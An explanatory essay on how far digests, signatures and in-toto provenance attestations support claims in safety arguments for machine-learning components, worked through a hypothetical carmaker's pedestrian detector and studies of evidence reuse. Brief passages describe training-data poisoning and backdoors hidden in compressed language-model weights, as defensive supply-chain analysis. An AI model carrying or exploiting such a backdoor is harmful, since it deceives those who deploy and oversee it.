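# What signatures and provenance attestations can prove in a safety argument

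## Safety arguments, signatures and attestations

A safety argument is a structured set of claims, inferences and evidence meant to show that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers write them for medical devices, military equipment, vehicles and other systems. When part of the system was produced by machine learning, the argument must also cover the data and model files. The evidence about those files now includes cryptographic digests, digital signatures, and signed statements about how a dataset or model was made.

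A computer can check a signature very quickly, and the result is a yes or no. The engineer wants to know something less clear-cut, such as whether a network trained on the signed data will handle the roads it is used on. Getting from the signature check to that conclusion takes several separate inferences, and it is easy to make them all at once without noticing.

### Claims, inferences and evidence

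In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues describe how safety arguments are usually built. The person writing the argument starts with a claim about the whole system and breaks it into narrower claims, until a test report or a design analysis can directly support each claim at the bottom. Their example is a hypothetical insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Below it are five claims that the designers have adequately mitigated the risk from a credible hazard, one each for hypoglycaemia (blood sugar too low, here from too much insulin), hyperglycaemia, electric shock, infection, and an allergic reaction to the materials. The hypoglycaemia claim then splits again by the ways the pump delivers insulin: a slow background infusion, a mealtime or correction dose, and the priming of the pump.

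The links in such a structure are also assertions. Whoever links the five hazard claims to the top claim asserts that those five are enough to support it. If the designers overlooked a sixth hazard, the inference fails even though every claim beneath it is true. Most of these inferences are inductive, so the premises make the conclusion probable but don't guarantee it.

The same goes for the link between a claim and its evidence. A stress-test report supports "this component tolerates its operating forces" only if it was the right sort of test and the testers followed the procedure. Hawkins and colleagues list ways in which software testing can let a claim down, and two of them matter a good deal here. The testers may have tested a different version from the one in the product, or the results may have become corrupted between collection and analysis. Digests are good at catching both. They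 do nothing about the rest of the list, such as test cases that miss part of the safety requirements. (The reasons for trusting a piece of evidence go, on this scheme, into a separate confidence argument.)

### The pedestrian detector

In a hypothetical case, a carmaker buys a pedestrian detector, which is software that finds people in images from a car's camera. The supplier delivers 400,000 labelled images, the pretrained network it started from, which it downloaded from a public repository, and the final weights, which are the numbers that training produced and the detector runs on. It also delivers two signed documents, a list of digests and a provenance statement. The provenance statement lists the cities where the supplier collected the images, the checks it made on the labels, and the code it used for training.

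This division of labour is common. One reason the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) gives for signing models is that the team that trains a foundation model is generally not the team that deploys it. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes car manufacturers that buy software from integrators, who assembled it from several suppliers' components.

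The supplier is the attesting party, which makes the signed statement. The carmaker is the relying party, which uses that statement to decide whether to accept the files and, later, whether to rely on them in its safety argument. The pretrained network has a separate author, with whom the carmaker has no dealings.

### Digests

A cryptographic hash function *H* takes a file *m* of any length and returns a short output of fixed length, the digest *d* = *H*(*m*). SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest whether the input is one photograph or the whole image set. The digest is usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing a single bit of the input produces a completely different digest.

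*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), which describes a system for signing datasets and models, names two properties of a good hash function: it is difficult to find two inputs with the same digest (collision resistance), and it is difficult to find an input that produces a given digest (preimage resistance). If nobody can find two inputs with the same digest, nobody can build a doctored image set whose digest matches that of the delivered one, so a few dozen characters can identify the exact bytes.

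The *Secure Hash Standard* (2015), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes digests as a way to detect whether a message has changed since someone generated its digest. A digest computed after a file was damaged will therefore match the damaged file. A digest alone also does not show who computed it, so an attacker who can replace the image set on a download server can often replace the digest printed beside it.

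### Signatures and certificates

Signatures deal with that second weakness by tying a digest to a key. The procedure in NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) starts from a pair of keys, a private one that the signer keeps secret and a public one that it can hand to anybody. To sign *m*, the signer computes the digest and puts it through a signing algorithm together with the private key:

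*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*))

The verifier holds some file *m′*, which may or may not be *m*. It recomputes the digest with the same hash function and runs

Verify(public key, *H*(*m′*), *s*)

and gets yes or no. A yes is strong evidence that somebody with the private key signed exactly these bytes. The mathematics covers keys and bytes only, and the rest depends on conduct: NIST makes the security of the whole system depend on the signer keeping the private key secret, and warns that following the standard does not make a particular implementation secure. The algorithms age as well. NIST's *Digital Signatures* records two further standards, approved in August 2024, for schemes designed to resist quantum computers, which threaten the present ones. That is of some interest to a company whose cars stay on the road for fifteen years.

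To check the pedestrian detector, the carmaker first verifies the supplier's signature on the list of digests. It then computes a digest for every file it received and compares each one with its entry in the list. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a real format that works this way, with a single signature over a list of digests for all the files in a bundle, which can include weights, configuration files and datasets. If an image has been substituted, its digest will not match its entry in the list.

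A public key is only a long number, so the carmaker still needs a reason to think it belongs to this supplier. One such reason is a certificate, a signed statement by a certificate authority that a given public key belongs to a named party. The carmaker checks the authority's signature with the authority's own public key, which it must already have from a source it trusts.

Signatures vary in how strongly they establish who signed. With a self-signed certificate, the key holder vouches for its own key. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* notes that many organisations' security policies discourage this. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, binds short-lived keys to accounts people already have and records the signatures in a public log. OMS accepts all of these methods, as well as bare keys with no certificate. Two models can therefore carry valid signatures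 in the same format but give the relying party quite different grounds for believing it knows who signed them.

### Attestations and the in-toto form

If the supplier had signed only the weights file, the signature would verify, but it could mean "we trained this", "we tested this" or "this is fit to put in a car". According to *Software attestations* from SLSA, a project that sets levels of assurance for how software is built, a raw signature implies a single bit of information, and the signer and verifier have to agree in advance on its meaning. An attestation puts that meaning in writing, as a signed statement by an identified party about an artifact. An artifact can be any file or collection of files, including datasets and model weights.

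The common format comes from in-toto, an open-source framework for verifiable claims about how people produce software. An in-toto attestation is built in layers.

| Part | What it holds | In the supplier's provenance statement |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The artifacts in question, each identified by digest, with an optional name | The delivered files |
| Predicate type | An identifier for the kind of assertion that follows | Provenance |
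| Predicate | The assertions themselves | Cities of collection, label checks, training code |
| Envelope | The encoded statement, a label for its format, and one or more signatures | The supplier's signature over all of the above |

The statement consists of the subject, the predicate type and the predicate, and the envelope wraps the statement. In practice, as Gan and Ghodsi show for Sigstore, a bundle holds the envelope and whatever the verifier needs to check it, such as a certificate chain or a public key.

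Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches the subject only by digest. The attestation therefore still applies if the carmaker renames the weights file, but not if someone changes even one weight and keeps the name. A subject can list digests from several hash functions, and a match on any one of them is enough, so the two sides have to agree on which functions they accept. Accepting an old, broken hash function would undo the protection that the newer ones give.

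SLSA allows the predicate to hold arbitrary metadata, and the signature shows only who created the attestation. Nothing in the format checks whether the predicate is true, so checking a signed attestation gives the same result whether the supplier wrote "Lyon" or "Oslo".

A provenance statement says where an artifact came from, who made it, how, and from what. In this format, it is an attestation with those facts in the predicate. The blog Engineer in Tokyo prints a real one for a piece of software. It lists the source repository at an exact commit, identified by digest, and names a GitHub-hosted machine as the builder. Software can record these facts while the build runs, but a person has to write down the supplier's cities and label checks at some point, because those are facts about camera vans and annotators rather than a computation.

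### Two official meanings of "attestation"

"Attestation" also has a meaning in computer hardware. RFC 9943, by Birkholz and colleagues, became an internet standard in March 2026 and gives two definitions of the term, both from NIST publications. The first describes a process in which the prover supplies a digital signature for a set of measurements stored securely in hardware, and the requester validates both the signature and the measurements. The second defines attestation as the issue of a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met.

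These two kinds of attestation have less in common than the shared word suggests. For the detector, an attestation of the hardware kind might be a chip in the training server signing digests of the program that the server loaded, which involves no judgement. An attestation of the requirements kind might be a declaration that the label checks meet a standard the carmaker has set. That is entirely a judgement, and the definition does not require a digital signature. The carmaker could reasonably take "attested" on a delivery note to mean either. RFC 9943 does not choose between them and suggests qualifying the term to suit the audience.

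From here on, "attestation" by itself means a signed statement by an identified party about an artifact, and the hardware kind is always "hardware attestation". This is broader than the NIST sense of a declaration that requirements were met, so it includes a supplier's signed list of the cities where it took photographs.

### The chain of claims

The carmaker now runs its checks on the delivery, and they all pass. It would like to conclude that the detector learned from suitable data, which requires five claims.

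1. **The bytes are unaltered.** The files on the carmaker's disk are, bit for bit, the ones whose digests the signed list contains.
2. **This party signed.** The supplier made the signature, as opposed to someone else who got hold of its key or a stranger using its name.
3. **What it says is true.** The images do come from the named cities, people did carry out the label checks, and the named code did produce the weights.
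4. **The data is clean.** It contains no planted samples, and no labelling or recording errors that matter for the use.
5. **The data is representative.** It covers the conditions in which the car will drive, in proportions adequate for the claim that the carmaker makes from it.

Each claim needs its own support because each is about something different. The claims concern, in order, the files, control of a key, past events in streets and offices, the content of the images, and how those images relate to roads the car has yet to drive on. "Chain" describes the order in which people rely on the claims and doesn't mean that each one entails the next. If the supplier had lied about the cities, the data could still be representative, but the carmaker would have lost its reason for thinking so.

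A signature covers only the file that was signed, which may not be the file that runs. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that publishers of language models sign the full-precision weights, while people who run models on their own machines typically use a compressed version, often made by a third party. The publisher's signature does not cover the compressed file. The third party could sign it, but that signature would verify even if the file contained a backdoor. Similarly, if the carmaker's engineers compress the detector to fit the chip in the car, the supplier's list of digests no longer describes what the car runs.

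NIST's account of a signature covers only the first two claims, that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. Kainan and Hershman (2026) set the same limit for attestations in *Agentic process evidence*: a valid signature shows that a configured signer produced the payload, but not that the assertions inside are true or that the signer included every relevant fact. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) treats signed attestations as strong sources for an artifact's identity, integrity and production history, but not automatically as proof that a system is safe.

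People who work on signing know these limits, but their wording sometimes overstates what a signature proves. Maruseac and colleagues define model signing narrowly, as a verifiable record of a model's origin and integrity. Later in the same announcement, they say the format lets organisations verify the "integrity, provenance, and trustworthiness" of machine learning artifacts, though no part of the procedure they describe tests trustworthiness.

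## Where signature evidence belongs in a safety argument

The carmaker now has to decide where its folder of passed checks belongs in its safety argument. In 2011, Hawkins and colleagues proposed separating the argument that a system is safe from a second argument that the first deserves belief. This layout mostly rules out placing the checks directly under a claim about safety as evidence.

### Two arguments instead of one

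They complained that safety arguments had become too large to follow. Authors included anything that might bear on safety, and nearly everything about a project does, including its test plans, development tools and version control. In arguments that large, necessary steps went missing and reviewers struggled to see the weak points.

In their replacement, the safety argument contains only what plays a direct part in the causal chain to a hazard. Every claim in it must be about the system, its parts or their properties. Development documents, such as test reports, may appear only as evidence or context. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument, and its claims are mostly about those documents and the processes that produced them.

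A signed list of digests identifies files and who vouched for them. Verifying who sent the carmaker its images does not itself make pedestrians safer, so the record of that check belongs in the confidence argument, as evidence about other evidence. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) reports that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, considers an argument valid if evidence supports every claim and the evidence is itself valid, meaning that factual, objective data support it. Signatures are relevant to the second condition.

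Some authors see no need for two arguments. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) holds that justified confidence in an inference and in all its premises already implies confidence in the conclusion, which "removes the need for a special 'confidence argument'". This seems logically right, and an author who justifies every step of a single argument can get the same result. Splitting is still useful in practice, because passed signature checks listed under "the training data is adequate" look like support for that claim, and the mistake is easier to spot when the checks have to go in a separate argument.

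### Assurance claim points

A confidence argument could become as unwieldy as the safety arguments it was meant to tidy up. Hawkins and colleagues therefore attach each piece of it to a marked link in the safety argument, called an assurance claim point. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety arguments, the mark is a small black rectangle on the line between two boxes. It shows that the author has made an assertion there and must justify it.

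The mark can go on an inference from subclaims to a claim, the link between a claim and its evidence, or the link to context. Context is background information that the author asserts suits this part of the argument, such as a list of the weather conditions in which the detector must work. At each marked point, the confidence argument gives grounds for the assertion and accounts for any assurance deficits, the remaining gaps in knowledge.

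Signatures can help with evidence and context. If the carmaker's safety board signs the list of weather conditions, a reviewer can confirm that the argument cites the list the board approved, though the list may still leave out fog. Signatures offer almost no help with an inference, because they can't show whether the five hazards in an argument are all the hazards there are.

Hawkins and colleagues also suggest looking for weaknesses that several lines of argument share. Signatures can easily create such a weakness. If the supplier signs the images, the weights and its own test report with the same key, a thief who copies that key undermines all three. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns more generally against pooling evidence without considering dependence and common causes of failure.

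### Trustworthiness and appropriateness

Hawkins and colleagues divide confidence in a piece of evidence into trustworthiness and appropriateness. Trustworthiness is freedom from flaw, close to what lawyers mean by the integrity of evidence. Appropriateness is whether the evidence is right for the claim. They put the two under separate headings because trustworthiness is generally easier to argue, and so that the argument's author attends to both. Signatures make trustworthiness even easier to argue.

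In their insulin pump example, the safety argument relies on the pump's design document. They raise two doubts about the document's trustworthiness: the word processor may have corrupted it, or the argument may cite the wrong version. They also doubt its appropriateness, because a patient may have altered the pump so that an accurate document no longer describes it. A digest can show whether the argument cites the right version if somebody recorded the digest of the approved document. It can reveal corruption only if the corruption happened after that recording. It can't reveal a change to the pump, because the document stays the same. The carmaker creates a similar problem if it compresses the detector after testing it.

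The six ways in which Hawkins and colleagues say testing can mislead look like this for the detector. (A test oracle is whatever decides if an output was correct.)

| Problem | Example | What digests and signatures add |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong version tested | Testers run the weights from before the last round of training | They expose it, if the report gives the digest of the tested weights and someone compares it with the car's |
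| Results corrupted before analysis | A copying error cuts off the last two nights of results | They expose it, if the testers computed a digest at collection |
| Poor test cases | No test includes a wheelchair user | Nothing |
| Weak coverage | Very few tests combine rain and darkness | Nothing |
| Faulty oracle | Annotators left out people half hidden by parked cars, so the scoring ignores those misses | Nothing |
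| Procedure not followed | Testers rerun failed cases until they pass | The name of whoever signed the report |

Even the first two answers depend on someone comparing the digest in the test report with the digest of the weights in the car. Hashing can't detect the remaining problems because a hash function processes a wrong label the same way as a correct one.

It is possible to build this limit into software. In *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, every source of evidence has a profile, set independently of the source, which lists the properties that the source can establish. For an item of evidence *e*, the properties that count are

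TrustedProps(*e*) = properties(*e*) ∩ Cap(source(*e*))

where properties(*e*) is what the item claims to show and Cap(source(*e*)) is the profile of its source. Suppose the supplier's signed statement claims to establish the identity of the files, their production history and their suitability for city driving. If the profile for signed provenance statements contains only identity and production history, suitability drops out of the intersection. The strict version of the scheme goes further and rejects the whole item for overreaching. A claim then has sufficient support only when the trusted properties of the passing items together cover everything the claim requires, and no supporting item reports a failure or error.

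This design is a proposal with no demonstrated benefit in production. Someone must still write the profiles, which requires judging what is appropriate. The design's advantage is that they make this judgement openly and before reading a particular supplier's confident wording.

### Measured claims and useful claims

Assurance 2.0, a stricter method for writing safety arguments, addresses whether evidence is appropriate by requiring two claims where most authors would make one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, call these a claim about "something measured", which describes what the evidence is, and a claim about "something useful", which describes what the evidence means for the system. The argument's author must also cite a theory that explains why the first claim supports the second.

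One of their examples comes from software testing. The measured claim is that engineers derived tests from the requirements and achieved MC/DC, a demanding level of coverage of the decisions in the code. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code. The theory connecting the two claims explains how the tests work, how engineers measure coverage and which conclusions the coverage can support. Experts develop and review that theory outside the argument, which cites it and adds side-claims, for instance that the theory is credible and that the engineers applied it properly.

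For the carmaker's signature check, the measured claim is that every delivered file matches its entry in the list, and that the signature on the list verifies under a certain public key. Cryptography supplies a good theory for inferring from this a useful claim, that these are the files the key holder signed. The side-claims are that the hash function and signature scheme are still sound, and that the key belongs to the supplier and has stayed secret. There is no theory to cite for the step from "these are the files the supplier signed" to "the data is adequate for driving at night", and an author who has to state one will notice the gap.

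Flawless measurements can still be used to support the wrong useful claim. Bloomfield and Rushby retell a well-known Second World War case in which the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Examiners had counted bullet holes per square foot on planes that came back: 1.11 in the engines, 1.55 in the fuel system and 1.73 in the fuselage. The counts measured damage, but the decision depended on survival, and the examiners had seen only planes that survived. The high count in the fuselage was therefore better evidence that a plane could take heavy damage there and still get home than that the fuselage needed armour. Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where the returning planes had fewer holes. Signing the table of counts would have protected the numbers from alteration, but it would not have made anyone less likely to conclude that the armour belonged on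 the fuselage.

Bloomfield and Rushby are also stricter than Hawkins and colleagues about inferences. They want subclaims to entail the claim above them, with a side-claim stating whatever else the entailment needs. If the subclaims only suggest the conclusion, they treat the step as fallacious or incomplete. The premises are still only plausible, so the conclusion is too. "The dataset is signed, therefore it is adequate" fails both standards, but the stricter one at least requires the writer to list what is missing.

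*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0* (2026) also weighs evidence numerically, using confirmation measures, but keeps logical indefeasibility (no remaining credible doubt could change the decision) and dialectical examination (active challenge to the argument) as the primary criteria.

The method was developed for systems such as flight controls and nuclear plants, but *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies it to an AI safety case about cyber misuse. That case includes the claim that incident monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within a day. A signed monitoring log could support a measured claim about which incidents the system flagged and when. Inferring from this that the system detects all novel attacks would require a theory about attacks that nobody has seen.

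### Keeping evidence and its provenance together

A test result is hard to use on its own. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, list what else a reader needs: the oracle, the test suite, how the testers generated the tests and measured coverage, the platform the tests ran on, and the versions of the software and its requirements. They recommend reviewing all of this as one package and then binding it together, for example with a cryptographic checksum, to preserve its integrity and coherence.

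Coherence, meaning that the signed files belong together, is easy to overlook. Suppose the carmaker's testers sign each results file and each set of weights separately. Someone could put the good results from March next to the weights from June, and every signature would still verify. A single signature over a package that contains the results, the digest of the tested weights and the digest of the test images makes that swap detectable.

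*Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020) has a small example of such a record, without the cryptography. The record links a proof about Tokeneer, a secure entry system, to the activity that produced it, and gives the activity's start and end dates as 2 and 10 April 2019. A reviewer can see how and when the proof was produced, but the dates don't help them judge whether it proves the right property, which is a matter of appropriateness.

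### When the check runs in the car

Besides giving reviewers something to read, a signature can control what the car loads. Each time the car starts, its computer can verify a signature on the detector's weights and refuse to load them if verification fails.

That check is a safety mechanism because it interrupts, at the start, a sequence that could end in harm. Someone with access to a workshop port could alter the weights, the altered detector could miss a pedestrian, and the car could fail to brake. Under the causal-chain rule of Hawkins and colleagues, the claim that the car does not run altered weights belongs in the safety argument itself. If altered weights could not lead to a hazard, for example because the network only picks music, the check would not belong there.

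We can tell the two roles apart by asking what would change if the signature were removed. If the carmaker loses the supplier's signed list after the review, the car drives as before, and the only change is that there is less reason to trust the argument. If an engineer removes the load-time check, a car with altered weights starts normally.

Aviation has a closely related mechanism. DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, includes an objective called software load control, which concerns safeguards on how program code and parameter files are loaded into the equipment. Bloomfield and Rushby use it to show that a one-line item of evidence can require much more than the single observation it appears to report. Supporting the statement "software load control is established" requires a theory of which safeguards are necessary and how they work, and then an evaluation of every file the objective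 covers.

The carmaker's mechanism needs similar evidence. Engineers should try to load weights with one altered bit, with a signature from the wrong key, and with no signature at all. They also need to show what the car does after a refusal, because a car that rejects its weights has no working pedestrian detector. If automatic braking then switches off without telling the driver, the check has replaced one hazard with another. A genuine approval can also be out of date, so *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* calls for a fresh check immediately before an action such as writing firmware to a device.

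A load-time check does not improve a poor detector. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, traces dangerous outputs to insufficiencies in the trained model, which certain inputs expose and which may come from limits in the training data or the architecture. Burton leaves faults in the hardware and software that run the model to existing functional safety standards. The check can stop somebody from replacing the supplier's weights, but if the supplier's training images contained no wheelchair users, cars that pass the check still run a detector trained without them.

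The same check can be evidence in both arguments. In the insulin pump example, Hawkins and colleagues cite the pump's tamper checks in the confidence argument, as a reason to think the design document still matches the device. The carmaker can likewise cite its load-time check as a reason to think the detector on the road is the one it tested.

### The detector's argument, wrong and repaired

The wrong argument has two nodes.

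- Claim: the training data is adequate.
  - Evidence: the supplier signed the dataset, and the signature verifies.

The evidence is trustworthy, but nothing in the argument makes it appropriate. The argument includes no context specifying what the data should be adequate for, and no theory connecting signing with adequacy. The same argument could be made for any 400,000 signed files, whatever they contained.

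The repaired safety argument starts from a claim about the detector.

- G1, claim: the detector with digest *d* finds pedestrians at the required rate in the conditions set out in C1.
  - C1, context: the roads, weather, light and distances, how much of a person may be hidden, and how many misses in a row are tolerable.
  - G2, claim: the training data is adequate for C1.
    - G3, claim: the data is clean. Evidence E1: an audit of the labels and a search for planted images.
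    - G4, claim: the data is representative. Evidence E2: a comparison of the images with C1.
  - G5, claim: the detector reaches the required rate in tests on images that the supplier did not use for training. Evidence E3: the test report.
  - G6, claim: the car runs only the weights with digest *d*. Evidence E4: the attempts to load altered weights.

G1 names an exact version, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends for the top claim of such an argument. The detail in C1 follows Burton, who points out that "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to test until someone defines what counts as a pedestrian, how far away the pedestrian is, and how many consecutive errors the system can tolerate.

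The signature record then goes into the confidence argument, at the following links.

- E1 to G3, and E2 to G4. Matching digests show that the auditors examined the images on the signed list and not a tidier sample. They do not show that the supplier trained the detector on those images, which depends on the provenance statement being true. Whether the audit could have found a planted image is a question of appropriateness, and needs its own answer.
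- E3 to G5. The signed test package contains the digest of the weights that the testers ran, and it equals *d*. If the carmaker compresses the detector for the car's chip, *d* has to be the digest of the compressed file, and the testers have to run that file.
- C1 to G1. A signature shows that this is the approved description of the driving conditions. Someone still has to argue that customers will drive in those conditions.
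- G2, G5 and G6 to G1. This is an inference, and the signature record adds nothing to it.

Only G6 uses a signature inside the safety argument, and there the signature is part of the car.

Where G2 belongs is open to dispute. Burton counts the training data as part of the machine learning system under assurance and treats its limits as a cause of failure, which puts G2 in the causal chain. A strict reader of Hawkins and colleagues could reply that the images are not part of the car and move G2 into the confidence argument, at the link between E3 and G5, as a reason to expect the test results to hold on the road. Both versions need the audit and the comparison with driving conditions, and the supplier's signature cannot replace either.

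## Showing that a dataset or model file is unaltered

Signatures support the first of the five claims in the chain, that the bytes are unaltered, better than they support the other four. The carmaker can show that its files are the ones the supplier signed, and can show this with more certainty than almost anything else in its safety argument. The conclusion is narrow, though, and some ordinary mistakes let the check pass while the car runs a different file.

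### The check, step by step

The supplier's list *L* gives each file's path and digest, and *s* is the signature on the list. The procedure below mostly follows *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group.

1. Decide whose signature to accept, and verify *s* on *L* with that party's public key.
2. Recompute the digest of every file as it now stands on the disk.
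3. Compare each result with the entry for the same path. A single mismatch fails the whole check.
4. Confirm that every file the software will load has an entry in *L*.

The signature check comes first because matching files against an unverified list proves very little. Step 4 is easy to forget because a program that only goes through the list won't detect files that aren't on it.

### What a pass establishes

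The conclusion depends on three properties of the cryptography.

- **Unforgeability.** Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a message that the key holder never signed, even after seeing many genuine signatures. So if *s* verifies, the key holder signed this list.
- **Second-preimage resistance.** Given one file, it is infeasible to find a different file with the same digest. An outsider therefore can't replace a signed image with another that matches its entry.
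- **Collision resistance.** This property, defined earlier, matters when the attacker can choose both files. A dishonest subcontractor could otherwise prepare two images with one digest, hand over the harmless one for signing, and swap in the other later.

Finding a collision takes far fewer attempts than matching a given file, about 2¹²⁸ rather than 2²⁵⁶ for an ideal 256-bit hash function. With the older function MD5, researchers can easily produce collisions but still have no practical way to match a given file. Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, complained that published training data rarely came with more than an MD5 hash on a website. Such a hash offers no protection against the subcontractor, who could produce a collision.

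If all four steps pass, the carmaker can conclude that the bytes it holds are the ones the key holder signed, unless someone has stolen the key or broken one of the algorithms, or the verifier is faulty.

### Changes before signing

This conclusion covers only the time since signing. The Coalition for Secure AI describes the guarantee as running from when the producer assembled and signed the files to when the consumer verifies them. Suppose the supplier collected its images in March, in May an annotator deleted the labels on everyone in a wheelchair, and in June the supplier signed the files. The list then contains the digests of the damaged label files, so the check will pass.

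Signing earlier shortens the unprotected period. The coalition recommends signing as soon as an artifact exists, because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication. It also sees value in signing again at publication. The supplier could sign the images when the camera vans return, then sign the whole dataset after labelling. Comparing the two lists would reveal any image that changed in between. The comparison would not help with the labels, which didn't exist at the first signing.

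Stokes and colleagues proposed hashing and signing datasets, training software and models to prevent data poisoning, where someone maliciously alters training data. In their procedure, the creator makes the signed record after generating the dataset, so the method can prevent only later poisoning. It doesn't cover images that someone planted before then or web images that changed before anyone collected them.

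### Carrying test results over

The strongest legitimate use of a digest is to show that two files are identical. Suppose the carmaker's testers ran weights with digest *d* and measured how often the detector missed a pedestrian. If the file in the car also has digest *d*, it is the same file, and the measurement applies equally to it. This step requires no sampling or trust in the supplier, and it requires no signature if the carmaker computed both digests itself.

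The test result that carries over applies to the weights together with the software and hardware that ran them. A model file can remain byte-identical while the software that loads it changes (Dhekne, 2026). *Modelstamp* describes a tool of the same name that stores a record beside each model, containing the model's digest and the versions of selected software packages. Before loading the model, the tool checks this record against the current file and package versions. For the detector, an update to the library that resizes camera images could change what the network receives while *d* stays the same. The test report should therefore also identify that library and the chip.

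A compressed copy of the weights has a different digest, so it needs its own tests. The carmaker can also rerun the compression on the tested weights and check whether it produces the same bytes. A match shows only that the file was made by compressing those weights, and the compressed detector might still miss more people than the original.

Even that weaker result is hard to get for other people's files. Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded repositories of compressed language models in GGUF, a common format for running models locally, and found 198 that contained usable files. None recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, so none gave everything needed to repeat the compression. They then tried to reproduce 4-bit files from four repositories that disclosed more than most, and the published details alone reproduced none of them. When they added a compiler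 setting for how arithmetic is rounded and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part of the network, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on one type of processor and five of eight on another.

So the usual obstacle to repeating the compression is missing records, and a carmaker that compresses the model itself can keep the necessary ones. But repeating the compression would not reveal whether an attacker had designed the full-precision weights to become harmful when compressed without tampering.

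### Reusing old results: a replay of 714 pipelines

Carmakers often retrain detectors and change the surrounding code, and repeating every test after each change is expensive. They can use digests to decide which old results still apply. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) sets out when reusing results this way is safe and measures how often it goes wrong.

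On their definition, a signed result is valid for a new release if it meets six conditions:

- a key authorised for that particular check signed it;
- the rules for the check, meaning its declared inputs, maximum age and permitted signers, are unchanged;
- the intended use and deployment setting are the same;
- the recorded digest of every declared input equals the digest of that input in the new release;
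- the result has not passed its maximum age;
- the result was a pass.

Researchers built a release gate, a program that allows or blocks a release, and tested it on nine manipulations and faults. The full gate blocked eight. A simpler gate blocked three. It checked only that signatures were valid, that no required result was missing, and that the release named the current policy. It let through a fairness result for an older dataset, a result copied from another deployment, and a robustness pass signed by the model's own developers, among others. All three had valid signatures.

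The ninth fault passed every gate. Someone had changed how a fairness test defined its groups, but nobody had declared that definition as an input, so every recorded digest still matched. This is a weakness of the fourth condition, which covers only declared inputs.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla measured how common such gaps are by replaying 38,083 commits (saved changes) from 714 public projects. All of the projects used Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that reruns a pipeline step only when the step's definition or one of its declared inputs changes. For each step, they traced which local code it imported and which configuration files it named, and compared these with the step's declared inputs. They counted a reused result as outdated if any of that code or configuration had changed.

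| Rule for rerunning steps | Steps rerun | Commits reusing an outdated result | The same, counting changes to the software environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared inputs only | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Declared inputs and imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Those, and the software environment | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Declared inputs, but rerun everything if an undeclared file changes | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

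Reuse under DVC's own rule saved 83.4% of the work, and the errors were concentrated in 31% of the projects. Adding imported code to the declarations removed most of these errors with very little extra computation. Evaluation steps were affected most, with 4.9% of their reused results outdated. This is a problem for a safety argument because it uses those results as evidence.

An outdated result may still be correct. The researchers inspected 40 of these events by hand and found a real undeclared input in 36, but the change was likely to affect the output in only 14. From this they estimate that about 1.2% of commits reused a result that had plausibly changed. They tried to confirm the estimate by rerunning steps, but only three of 40 sampled events gave a usable comparison, and the output differed in one of those three.

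One case comes from the office that values homes for tax in Cook County, Illinois. The script that evaluates its valuation model calculates statistics on how uniform and fair the valuations are. Just before that step, the script was supposed to raise any estimate below 1 to 1, but it instead lowered any estimate above 1 to 1. A developer corrected the line in January 2024. DVC would have kept the old statistics after the fix, because the script was not a declared input. The maintainers declared their scripts as inputs that August, and the replay found no outdated reuse in the 141 commits that followed.

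The 3.3% is a poor guide to what a carmaker should expect, because public DVC projects include a lot of coursework and commits are not releases. But the same kind of failure can happen at a carmaker. If the script that scores the detector is missing from the declared inputs, a signed test report can match the weights and images and still contain results from a scoring method that the carmaker has since corrected.

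### Valid signatures on the wrong files

The list *L* might cover the weights but leave out a configuration file that sets how confident the detector must be before it reports a pedestrian. Anyone who can edit that file can make the detector miss people without changing any signed file. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), teams commonly sign only some of the files in a release and keep editing templates and metadata afterwards. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs closes this gap.

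Verification tools also let users exclude files from the check. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, a guide to checking signed add-ons for AI agents, says that strict verification should fail if someone has added an unsigned file, but it gives an option to ignore such files. The command in IBM's *Signature verification* skips two named paths that belong to the version-control system, which is reasonable as long as the model loads nothing from them. The carmaker's record of the check should include the exact command, because the meaning of "verified" can depend on the options used.

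An outdated file can still have a valid signature. Suppose the supplier's January detector often missed people carrying umbrellas, and the supplier fixed this in April. The January files would still pass the signature check if the download server delivered them, whether by mistake or because an attacker wanted the old fault back. The check accepts anything the supplier ever signed with that key. The carmaker can prevent this by specifying the expected digest in advance and rejecting any file that doesn't match. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, calls this digest pinning and recommends it against both stale references and compromised storage. Digest pinning requires someone to update the expected digest when a new version comes out.

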